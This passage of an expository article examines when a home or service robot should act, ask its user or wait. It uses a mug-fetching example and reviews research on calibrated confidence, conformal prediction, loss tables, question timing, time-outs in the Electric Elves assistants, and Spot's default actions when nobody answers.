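These penalties can also be applied to the mug, although the numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured how much trouble a wrong mug causes a household. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for delivering a mug, 10 more if the mug is unacceptable, and 3 for asking a question. The user always knows whether the red mug will do, so r is 1 and the robot should ask if the chance that the mug will do is below 0.70.

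Suppose the chance is 0.6. The robot can also open the dishwasher, which carries a penalty of 1 and has a 0.5 chance of revealing the blue mug.

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| brings the red mug | 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.0 |
| asks, then brings the right mug | 3 + 1 = 4.0 |
| looks in the dishwasher, and brings the red mug if the blue one isn't there | 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.0 |
| looks in the dishwasher, and asks if the blue mug isn't there | 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 |

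Looking first has the lowest expected penalty here because half the time the robot finds the mug and doesn't need to ask. Looking first is better than asking straight away whenever the chance of finding the mug is above one in three, which is the penalty for looking divided by the penalty for asking. The robot can estimate that chance from its survival curves and from where the mug has turned up before.

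The best choice depends on the probability that the red mug will do. Up to 0.70, the robot should look again and then ask. Between 0.70 and 0.80, it should look again and bring the red mug if it finds nothing. Above 0.80, looking again is not worthwhile, and the robot should bring the red mug at once.

If the user says no to the red mug, the robot still has to find the blue one, but the table doesn't count the extra effort of that search. Counting it would add to the expected effort of asking first and strengthen the case for opening the dishwasher.

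The penalty for a mistake matters even more. If the user would just send the robot back, adding a penalty of 2, the expected penalty for bringing the red mug is 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8. Asking is then never worthwhile, because a question adds a penalty of 3. If the mug contains turpentine from cleaning paintbrushes and a mistake adds a penalty of 50, the robot should ask unless it is at least 94% sure.

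The disadvantage of asking a question isn't fixed either. Studies of how people respond to interruptions can help to estimate it, but it also depends on the robot's other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent with several tasks and one person to help. If the agent searches for missing information itself, the person has more time to help with the other tasks, but if it asks, it can work on those tasks while it waits for the answer. A robot with a dozen things to fetch might therefore ask only about doubts that the user alone can settle, and ask early.

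### Questions that don't change the action

The robot also has to choose which question to ask. A common method is to pick the one that reduces uncertainty most, but Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that this can favour questions with no bearing on the task. For example, asking what the user is going to drink could separate tea from coffee, juice and water, but the answer wouldn't help if the robot would bring the same mug for all four.

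The program REVOIR keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each candidate question, it simulates the answer each guess would lead to and estimates how well the best action after that answer would turn out. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now.

They tested the program on household tasks in which the assistant has to discover a user's preferences. The program satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. A language model simulated the user, so the test shows that the program selects useful questions but doesn't show how real people would answer them.

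In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR often skipped the question when the simulated user could correct the assistant after it had acted. The reason is the same as for the robot, which shouldn't ask about the mug when sending it back carries a penalty of only 2. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and they asked for fewer clarifications the more reasoning effort they used.

A simpler rule compares uncertainty directly with the cost of interrupting. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use it for a robot that helps someone cook without knowing the dish. The robot asks when

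H(g) > C(t) × ln n,

where H(g) is the entropy of its beliefs about the goal, n is the number of goals it considers plausible, and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. C(t) is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row. In 967 simulated sessions, it asked about two questions per session. Its top guess was the right dish at 75% of steps or more, compared with 57.5% without questions.

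This rule suits cooking, where most wrong guesses add a step or two, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. If there is a 60% chance that the red mug is suitable, entropy is at 97% of its maximum for two options whether the mug is clean or full of turpentine, so the rule gives the same result in both cases.

### Why the model's own confidence is a poor guide

All these rules except a fixed habit of asking need a probability, and the obvious source is the model that controls the robot. Pathak and Krishna tested whether six open vision-language models could supply it. They made a simulated arm fail for known reasons, for instance by weakening its grip or making the object heavier. They then gave each model eight frames of the failure and had it choose a cause from a list that included "cannot be determined".

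The order of the answer options largely determined whether some models declined to give a diagnosis. With "cannot be determined" last, Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every failed grasp. With it first, the model chose it 3 to 6% of the time, and in one version it picked the second option in 33 of 35 cases. After the same change, Cosmos-Reason2's use of "cannot be determined" fell from 94% to 3% on failures to find an object. However, Cosmos-Reason2 and the related Cosmos3-Nano chose it for almost every failed grasp, whatever the order. That was reasonable, since the images show little about grip or weight, but both models also chose it for many failures whose cause was visible in the images.

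The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When the researchers removed the option to refuse, the numbers varied a little but were still unrelated to whether the answer was right. The only informative signal in the study was the output probability of Pixtral's chosen answer, and it was informative only when the model also had data from the arm's force sensors.

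The models also ignored the penalty for asking a question. They were correct on about 31% of failed grasps, so under the formula they should have asked when the penalty was up to about 5.3 and acted when it was higher. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10. Llama-3.2 asked in only 19 to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low.

The models did poorly partly because they lacked the right evidence. A small classifier trained on the arm's force measurements identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, while the best one trained on images reached 55%. The gap is partly due to the simulator, whose images don't show grip force, weight or friction. When the researchers gave the vision-language models the force measurements as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always naming the most common cause. None had done so from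 images of failed grasps. If reading the sensor carries a penalty of 0.5 and asking a question carries a penalty of 6 or more, reading the sensor is the better choice for four of the models. For the other two, it isn't worth even the 0.5 penalty, because Cosmos-Reason2 couldn't use the text and Llama-3.2 couldn't combine it with the images.

Questions did help, and four of the models reached 70 to 81% accuracy when they asked, close to the 80% reliability of the scripted person who answered. But that person named the cause in the same words as the list. When the reply was less direct, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. Under the 30-point rule, asking would then be worthwhile only if the model's own diagnosis was right less than 24% of the time, instead of 49%.

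These are small models, some several generations old, and each test had only 35 or 36 failures. Larger models may well do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend that whoever installs a robot should stage failures of each kind beforehand, measure how often its diagnosis is right, and use that figure for p. They also recommend measuring again whenever the model or the surroundings change. A home robot could similarly count how often its users accept a substitute, although it would have no data at first in a new household.

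### KnowNo and its guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) already used a set of test cases to correct a model's confidence. Its system, KnowNo, is the comparison in many later papers. KnowNo relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

1. A language model proposes up to four next steps, to which the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
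2. Beforehand, the researchers collect a calibration set, for example 400 situations in which they know the right option. For each one, they record a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They choose a success rate, say 85%, sort the 400 scores from low to high and take the one in position 341 (0.85 × 401, rounded up). Suppose it is 0.7.
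4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score would be at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the model gives "bring the red mug" a probability of 0.55 and "open the dishwasher" 0.35. Both options remain, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.12, only the first option remains, and the robot brings the mug.

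The guarantee is based on ranks. If the new situation is drawn from the same source as the 400 others, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. The chance that it falls within the first 341 of 401 positions is at least 85%, so the set contains the right option at least that often. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99% of them. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, but poor ones lead to larger sets and more questions. When the researchers replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, the share of kitchen tasks that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

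In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities did equally well but asked for help in 81% of trials, compared with 67% for KnowNo. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the grasping. In a longer sorting task with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of trials but needed help at least once in 92% of them.

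The guarantee limits how often the robot is wrong, but it doesn't account for how serious the mistakes are. At a probability of 0.80, KnowNo brings the red mug whether the loss from a mistake is 2 or 50. If 0.80 is accurate, acting in the second case has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11, compared with 4 for asking. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, it asks even if the user could send the mug back with almost no loss. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the method keeps the sets as small as possible on average, but this doesn't necessarily minimize the expected loss.

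The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly and on the robot having an accurate list of the objects around it. A stale record breaks the second condition. If it still lists the blue mug on the counter, the robot may be left with only one option, picking up the mug there, and it won't ask.

### Different costs for different mistakes

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, replaces the target success rate with a table of losses. The program decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and each combination has a loss:

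| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because a user who insists might still get the robot to follow it. The robot estimates the probability of each condition and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous. Carrying it out has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), and asking has an expected loss of p. The robot should therefore carry it out only if 5(1 − p) is less than p, which requires p to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. The same calculation gives a threshold of 2/3 if the instruction might be infeasible instead of ambiguous, and 18/19, or about 0.95, if it might be unsafe.

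With all four conditions in play, the robot carries out an instruction if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear, 7% of being ambiguous, 2% of being infeasible and 1% of being unsafe. The right-hand side is 0.57, so the robot goes ahead. If the instruction instead has a 4% chance of being ambiguous and a 4% chance of being unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.96, so the robot asks. A robot that used only a single confidence score of 90% would treat both cases the same way.

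The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 90% of the instructions rated 90% likely to be clear should be clear. Derner first tried having the model classify each instruction ten times and counting the votes. But the votes were unanimous for 74 to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model, so they seldom showed degrees of doubt.

To avoid treating a unanimous vote as certainty, the program adds a small number ν to the count for each condition. If all ten votes are for "clear", that condition gets a probability of (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and each of the other three gets ν/(10 + 4ν). By the rule above, the robot carries out the instruction only if 10 + ν is greater than 25ν, so ν must be below 5/12, or about 0.417. For two of the six model set-ups, the value fitted to household data was above this limit, and a robot relying on votes alone never carried out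 a clear instruction. One of the two values was only slightly too high, at 0.447.

CATWAY therefore combines the votes with the model's three ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky an instruction is. A logistic regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns the votes and ratings into probabilities. Derner then tested CATWAY, without changing anything, on other household instructions, on instructions for two other robots (an assembly arm and a delivery robot), and on smart-home navigation instructions from another research group. The table shows the average loss per instruction over the six set-ups.

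| Method | Household | Two other robots | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| conformal prediction on the ten votes | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| a prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| a prompt that asks for a decision | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY did better than the conformal rule only on household instructions, the kind it was fitted to, and the difference was significant for only two set-ups. On the other two sets, the conformal rule did about as well. The prompt that states the losses also came closer to CATWAY than the averages suggest. Outside the household set, CATWAY was significantly better than that prompt only for two set-ups in which the model answered without reasoning first. Some newer models therefore seem to take stated losses into account, unlike the six that Pathak and Krishna tested. The prompt also needs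 one call to the model per decision, while CATWAY needs eleven.

With CATWAY, none of the six set-ups carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions. With the prompt that states the losses, they carried out four in 852 decisions at the first step, a difference small enough to be chance. But CATWAY also carried out fewer of the clear instructions on the household set, 72% compared with 92% for the simple prompt, and mostly asked about the rest. Whether that is a good trade depends on the losses. Derner chose them to express a preference, and someone would have to set them for a real home.

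The models were small versions of Claude, GPT and Gemma, the user's replies were scripted, and no robot carried out the instructions. The models judged each instruction against a written description of the scene, which they had to take as correct. If someone has taken the blue mug but the description still puts it on the counter, the models would treat "bring me the blue mug" as clear, and CATWAY would send the robot to the counter without asking the user.

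## Putting the question to the user and handling delay or silence

The robot should ask whether the red mug will do when asking is less trouble than the mistakes it would prevent. How much the answer helps depends on what the robot says and when. The robot also needs a plan for when no answer comes, because the user may be on the phone, out of earshot or out of network range.

### What a usable question contains

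A poor question would be: "I can't find the mug. What should I do?" From this, the user can't tell which mug the robot was after, where it has looked, or what it could bring instead. The user will probably suggest the dishwasher, which the robot has already searched. A better question would be:

> "You asked for the blue mug. I saw it on the kitchen counter at nine this morning, but it isn't there now, or in the dishwasher. I can bring you a red mug from the shelf now, or search the cupboards for the blue one, which may take ten minutes. If you haven't answered by 3:15, I'll search the cupboards."

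The robot begins its question with what it expected and what it found, so the user can correct a false premise, such as that the blue mug still exists. It lists the places it has searched so the user can name one it missed. It gives both options with their consequences and says what it will do if nobody answers, so a user who is happy with that can ignore the question. The fallback here is plan repair, so the task stays the same if the user doesn't answer.

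This takes nearly half a minute to read aloud. A robot with a screen could speak only the choice and the deadline, and show the rest on the screen.

There is some evidence that people value reasons and alternatives. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people videos of a robot told to pick up a caddy, a container for parts, while a piece of plastic kept its gripper from closing. The viewers rated their trust in five versions of the robot from 1 to 7.

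| What the robot did | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| failed without mentioning it | 2.33 |
| failed, then said it couldn't pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| failed, then said its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
| said beforehand that it didn't think it could, and followed a new command to scoop | 4.01 |
| said so beforehand, and scooped up the caddy by its own choice | 4.53 |

Viewers trusted each of the last three versions significantly more than either of the first two, but the last three didn't differ significantly from one another. Admitting the failure without giving a reason made no measurable difference. The ratings don't separate the effect of the robot's wording from the effect of its success, since both robots that scooped also succeeded. Every viewer also saw the silent failure first. Scooping still gets the person the same caddy, so the study doesn't show whether people would trust a robot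 that chose a different object.

The robot has to give a reason that the person can use. In a demonstration with the same jammed gripper, the robot said that it couldn't fetch a screw "because grasping does not grasp". It could name the jam only by matching its recent failures with labelled records of earlier ones. For the mug, the robot should say that the counter was empty at three o'clock rather than that the action "pick" failed.

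### When people welcome a question

Shaikh and Goodrich (2019), in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, studied which events justify stopping to ask. Their simulated robot crosses an area with obstacles and moving enemies, on a route that a person has chosen by weighing speed, stealth and safety. When it stops, it displays a map with its position, the current route as a dashed line and a new route as a solid line. The person can stay with the current route or switch. The researchers compared three triggers for such a stop:

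- a fixed interval, whether or not anything has changed
- a mismatch between the current route and the person's priorities
- a detour, meaning that the new route passes the obstacles on a different side.

To detect a mismatch, the robot treats the priorities and the route's scores as two vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a person cares equally about speed and stealth, (0.5, 0.5), and the route scores (0.8, 0.8). The cosine is 1, a perfect match. If an enemy moves closer and the stealth score drops to 0.2, the cosine falls to 0.86. Because the cosine compares only proportions, it doesn't change when both scores fall by the same proportion. If both drop to 0.2, the cosine is still 1, although the route is now worse for both speed and stealth.

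Fifty people recruited online judged three still images for each trigger. They rated how satisfied they were with being asked at that point and how likely they were to recommend the new route, both on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Trigger | Satisfaction with being asked | Recommending the new route | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed interval | 2.93 | 2.82 | 2.87 |
| mismatch | 2.07 | 1.95 | 2.01 |
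| detour | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.81 |

The paper gives 1.82 as the overall mean for the mismatch trigger, but the rows of its table average 2.01. Using 2.01 doesn't change the order of the three triggers. People were near neutral about questions at fixed intervals and significantly happier with the other two triggers, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

The results for individual images suggest why. One of the three fixed-interval questions scored 2.04 for satisfaction, about as well as a mismatch question, and people also favoured the new route in that image (1.92). The other two scored worse, at 3.42 and 3.32. For nearly all the images, the people who were more satisfied with being asked were also the ones who wanted to switch. So the robot can check its plan on a schedule, as long as it asks the user only when the check finds a real choice.

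The people in this survey had nothing else to do, so it can't show how interruptions affect people who are busy. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments that do. Bailey and colleagues interrupted people working at a computer, either at a natural break or in the middle of a task. Those interrupted mid-task worked more slowly, made more errors, and felt more annoyed and anxious. Mannem and colleagues had a robot ask human teammates questions and varied the timing, the content and how close the robot stood. All three affected the teammates' performance, and people rated a robot that interrupted them as less usable.

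A robot that needs to ask about the mug should therefore wait for a break, such as the end of a phone call, if the delay does little harm. Meanwhile, it can do work that is useful whatever the answer, such as searching the next cupboard, since finding the blue mug would make the question unnecessary.

### Learning when to ask for help

A robot can also learn from past missions when a request for help pays off. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, describe such a method. Their robot explores unfamiliar ground while a person supervises from a distance. At each moment a program decides whether the robot should carry on or alert the supervisor, who can mark a point on the map for it to walk to. The program reads the robot's recent speed and movement, the area it has newly explored, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. It learned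 from 134 simulated missions, with rewards of three kinds:

- At every step, the program earns 1 point if the explored area grew and loses 1 if it didn't.
- If the person responds to an alert and the explored area then grows by Δ, the program earns 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which lies between 6 and 11. If the help brings no progress, it loses 1.
- If the person doesn't respond, it loses 1 if the robot makes progress anyway and earns 1 if the robot stays stuck.

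Under the last rule, an alert can be right even if nobody answers it. The program also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would help. It sent alerts mostly when it predicted that the robot would do poorly alone, and among those cases it sent them more often when it predicted that a person would help a lot.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in three ten-minute outdoor sessions while also checking the labels on photographs. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert when it had moved less than 4 centimetres for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

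| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by the person (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned program than with the fixed rule. People reported the highest workload when the robot never alerted them, because they had to keep watching it. A request takes some attention, but a well-timed one can also reduce the need to watch the robot. Trust in the robot and the rated usefulness of the alerts didn't differ significantly between conditions.

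In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments from the simulator, once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help, so its progress after an alert wasn't only due to recovering by itself. However, the simulated supervisors always answered immediately, unlike real ones.

The method would be hard to transfer to the mug. The program can use explored area to judge whether help was useful, but any similar measure of progress would give a high score to a robot that brings the red mug without asking. To learn when to ask about a substitute, the program would need the user's later judgment as its reward.

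### A button for the user

The robot can ask only about problems it notices. If it mistakes the red mug for the blue one, it has no reason to ask. Terashima and colleagues gave users a tablet with a single button for such cases. In a mock restaurant, the language model GPT-4o chose a robot waiter's next action after each step. When someone pressed the button, the model received only the customer's order, the list of completed actions and a notice that something had failed. It had to work out what had gone wrong and change the plan.

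Without the button, the robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 trials (55%). With the button, it did so in 43 of 50 (86%), including 8 trials that it recovered after a press. If those 8 had failed, the rate would have been 35 of 50 (70%), so the button accounts for only about half of the 31-point difference. The rest may be due to chance or to the two conditions having different participants.

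Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, and the feeling that it was unexpected fell from 3.0 to 2.5. Terashima and colleagues suggest that simply having a way to intervene reassures people, since most users never pressed the button. But the robot also made fewer mistakes in those sessions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Users pressed the button in 8 trials and the robot recovered in 8, so apparently nobody pressed it in the 7 trials that failed. Users caught only about half of the 15 initial failures, although they were standing close to the robot. A user at a desk in the study would see the wrong mug only on delivery. The button also works best when the order reveals the error, as when the robot picks up a cola for someone who ordered tea. If a user stops the robot because the red mug holds paintbrushes, neither the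 order nor the list of actions contains that reason, so the model has to guess.

### The Electric Elves

Even a well-timed question can go unanswered. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in the Electric Elves, software assistants used at the researchers' institute. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one person. It rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Most often, it had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best, but the other attendees had to wait while Friday waited for an answer.

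The first version learned from its users' answers. For each decision it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, the action the user preferred, and whether the user wanted Friday to make such decisions alone in future. When its learned rules told it to ask, it waited without any limit, and colleagues wasted their time waiting for a reply that never came. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. That led to new errors:

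- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time-out.

A time limit ends the wait, but it doesn't make the agent better at deciding. Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule, which had failed, with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of moves. They write H for handing the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for postponing the deadline. The fixed rule was H(5)A, which means asking, waiting five minutes and then acting. A longer strategy is HDHA, in which the agent asks, postpones the meeting, gives the user more time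 and then decides itself.

They compare strategies by expected utility. For asking and then acting at time T, it is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [Q_A − W(T)] × ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

where P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until t. The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers silence.

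Differentiating with respect to T gives the best time limit. If the user is equally likely to answer in any minute, at a rate r, the agent should keep waiting as long as

r × (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(T).

The agent should keep waiting while the chance of an answer in the next minute, multiplied by the improvement it would bring, is greater than the loss from waiting that minute. If the loss is the same every minute, neither quantity changes, so the agent should either act at once or wait for as long as it takes. A time limit makes sense only when the loss per minute grows.

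### A worked strategy for the mug

Suppose the mug is for a guest's coffee, and the user, who knows whether the red mug is clean, is on the phone. The numbers are again illustrative. Delivering a mug carries a penalty of 1, delivering an unsuitable one adds 20, and asking a question adds 3. The red mug has a 0.6 chance of being suitable. The user takes five minutes to answer on average, so r is 0.2 per minute. A guest hardly minds the first minutes of waiting but minds later ones more, so the penalty for waiting t minutes is 0.1t².

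If the robot brings the red mug at once, the expected loss is 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9. The user's answer would reduce this by 8, to 1. Waiting is worthwhile while 0.2 × 8 is greater than 0.2T, which is true for up to eight minutes. There is an 80% chance that the user will have answered by then.

The robot can also gain time by telling the guest that the coffee will be eight minutes late. Suppose this carries a penalty of 1 and restores the guest's patience to its starting level.

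| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| A: bring the red mug at once | 9.0 |
| H: ask, and wait as long as it takes | 9.0 |
| H(8)A: ask, and bring the red mug after eight minutes of silence | 8.0 |
| H(8)DH(8)A: ask, apologise to the guest after eight minutes, wait eight more, then bring the red mug | 7.4 |

Asking the user is better than not asking only if the robot limits how long it waits for an answer, because otherwise an occasional very long wait cancels the benefit. The apology adds a small further benefit.

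These results depend heavily on how quickly the user responds. If the user were out and took an hour on average to answer, the best time limit would be 40 seconds, and the robot would do better not to ask. Scerri and colleagues saw differences of this size among their users, who took about five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked whether they wanted to give a presentation.

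### What the assistants did in practice

The new version of Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a method that evaluates possible sequences of future events to find the action with the best expected result in each situation. Under one of its policies for meetings, Friday first asks the user and waits for an answer. If the user has neither answered nor turned up as the meeting approaches, Friday postpones it by 15 minutes without asking again.

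Whether postponing raised the calculated utility depended on where the user was. For a small meeting when the user was in the office, the utility was 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and 42.05 for asking, postponing and then acting. When the user was away from the department, adding the postponement lowered the utility from 31.4 to 28.0 because the extra time brought few additional answers. Asking and waiting forever had a utility of −277 with the user in the office and about −60 million with the user away, since the model assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially.

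Friday also asked most often when the penalty for postponing a meeting was moderate. A question is most useful then, because neither option is clearly better. Friday postponed without asking when the penalty was low, and kept the meeting time without asking when it was very high.

About ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually arranged at least half of those delays by itself. It never repeated the four errors. A high penalty for wrong cancellations made it ask before cancelling, and an infinite penalty for a fourth postponement limited it to three per meeting. This is unusually long use in a real workplace, but the users belonged to the researchers' own group, and there was no comparison group.

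A strategy can also include passing the decision to someone else. In simulations with 3 to 25 possible decision makers, 70% of the best strategies involved handing over the decision more than once. In a home, the robot could ask another resident if the user doesn't answer. That person may know that the red mug holds paintbrushes, which rules it out. But if the mug is clean, the other resident can only guess whether the user would accept it.

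### What Spot does when nobody answers

Spot, a commercial robot made by Boston Dynamics, often repeats inspection rounds that an operator has recorded. *Directed Exploration*, part of the company's documentation, describes what Spot does when something blocks the recorded path. Spot first tries other routes on its map and alternative points beside the path. If these fail, it uses its sensors to look for a way to a nearby point that the map doesn't connect to its present position. In the documentation's example, someone has closed a door that was open during recording and opened another, and Spot goes through the second door.

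By default, Spot reroutes around large obstacles without asking, though an operator can turn this off by unticking "Drive around large obstacles". Under the plan-or-task test, a new route to the same inspection point is plan repair, unless the operator chose the old route for a reason, such as avoiding a hazard. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* warn that an experimental planner, which may stray up to 6 metres from the recorded path instead of the default 1.5 metres, could take the robot into a hazardous or unwanted area. Operators can mark no-go regions, which lets the robot check a condition that would otherwise be unstated.

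When a step fails, Spot can put a question to the operator. Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation* specifies that the operator sees all possible actions as options. Whoever sets up the mission chooses how long the robot waits, with a minimum of 10 seconds, and which of four default actions follows if nobody answers:

| Default action | What Spot does |
|---|---|
| power off safely | sits down and switches off |
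| proceed if able | moves on to the next action, perhaps by a different route or without the missing data |
| return and try again later | goes back to its dock and tries again after a delay of at least 60 seconds |
| return and end | goes back to its dock and ends the mission |

The last two work only in missions with a dock. If Spot reaches the dock but can't connect to it, it asks again, and if nobody answers, it powers off. According to Boston Dynamics' *Autowalk Service*, each step has one setting for failing to reach a place and another for failing at the action there. A designer can therefore have the robot skip a photograph it can't take but stop if it can't get through a door.

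Ten seconds is very short for a person who isn't watching. Someone who takes five minutes on average, as the Electric Elves' users did at their workstations, would answer in time in only about 3% of cases, so the robot would almost always take the default action. Boston Dynamics' *Mission Service* also allows an automated process to answer the question, and gives "Is it safe to cross the street?" as an example.

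The documentation calls powering off the safest default, but it also includes a warning signal for ground on which the robot could become unstable if it sat down or switched off. After losing contact, the arm's behavior depends on how the object it is holding is labeled. If the object is labeled as something the robot can't carry, the arm lets go and folds away, which would spill a full mug. With other labels, the arm keeps hold of the object and either stops or folds away with it.

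A lost connection needs its own fallback, because the operator may never have seen the question. Spot's missions run on the robot itself and continue without contact. If the link fails while an operator is steering Spot directly, the standard response is to sit down and power off. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* can instead make Spot walk back along its recent path, up to a maximum distance, to try to regain contact. An operator has to switch the service on, and it doesn't carry over when another operator takes control. If Spot hasn't regained contact by the end of the walk, it sits down and powers off.

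Boston Dynamics leaves this feature off by default because an unsupervised robot can make things worse. A new obstacle may block the old path, and a trapped Spot may keep trying until its battery runs down. The company is more cautious about unsupervised movement than about detours, which suits a machine of about 30 kilograms near people better than a small robot with a mug. If the small robot loses its connection, it could sensibly put down anything fragile, finish searching the kitchen and return to the user, who can then answer in person.

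### What to store after the answer

Once the user answers, the robot has to decide how far the answer reaches. The same question about the red mug can produce three kinds of record:

| The user's answer | Record it as | Where it belongs and how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "The blue one broke last week." | a fact | in the environment model, with its source and time, until new evidence contradicts it |
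| "The red one's fine today." | a one-off choice | in the record of this errand, which ends with the delivery |
| "Never give me the red one." | a lasting preference | with this user's preferences, until the user changes it |

CarryOn's planner reads the user's preferences separately from its memory of places. This matters because the robot can use its camera to check what it remembers about places, but not what the user prefers.

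One answer can belong in more than one row. A user who says "No, that one's for paintbrushes" is rejecting the red mug now and also stating a fact, from which the robot may infer that it should never offer the mug for drinks. If someone later moves the paintbrushes to a jar and washes the mug, the reason for that inferred preference is gone. The robot should store the reason with the preference, so that when one changes, it reconsiders the other.

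Treating a one-off choice as a lasting preference is the more dangerous mistake. The first version of Friday built general rules from individual answers and ended up cancelling the director's meeting. Its successor let users state lasting rules themselves, and these worked as preferences because users specified when each one applied. Some users forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in particular situations, such as when they were in their office at the start of a meeting. The planner then avoided the forbidden action and earlier steps that could lead to it.

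To avoid a second interruption to ask "Just today, or always?", a robot could store each answer as a one-off choice and count the acceptances. If the user has accepted the red mug n times and never refused it, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another yes as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a mistake has a penalty of 10 and a question a penalty of 3, asking stops being worthwhile when this chance reaches 0.70. Two acceptances are enough, since they give 0.75. If the penalty for a mistake is 50, the threshold is 0.94 and the robot needs 15 acceptances. The estimate assumes that the occasions are alike, so answers about the user's own morning coffee shouldn't count towards what a guest gets.

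The robot should treat only an actual reply as an answer. If it brought the red mug because a time limit ran out, it should record "no answer", even if the user drank from the mug without comment. The restaurant customers let about half of the robot's failures pass without pressing the button, so a lack of complaint is weak evidence that the choice was right.

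## How much the robot should decide for itself

If a user has told the robot never to bring the red mug, the robot doesn't need to ask about it again. A household could set many more rules like this, have the robot ask about everything, or let it act first and report afterwards. The act-or-ask threshold helps with a single decision, but somebody still has to choose which kinds of decision the robot may make at all.

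### Four policies

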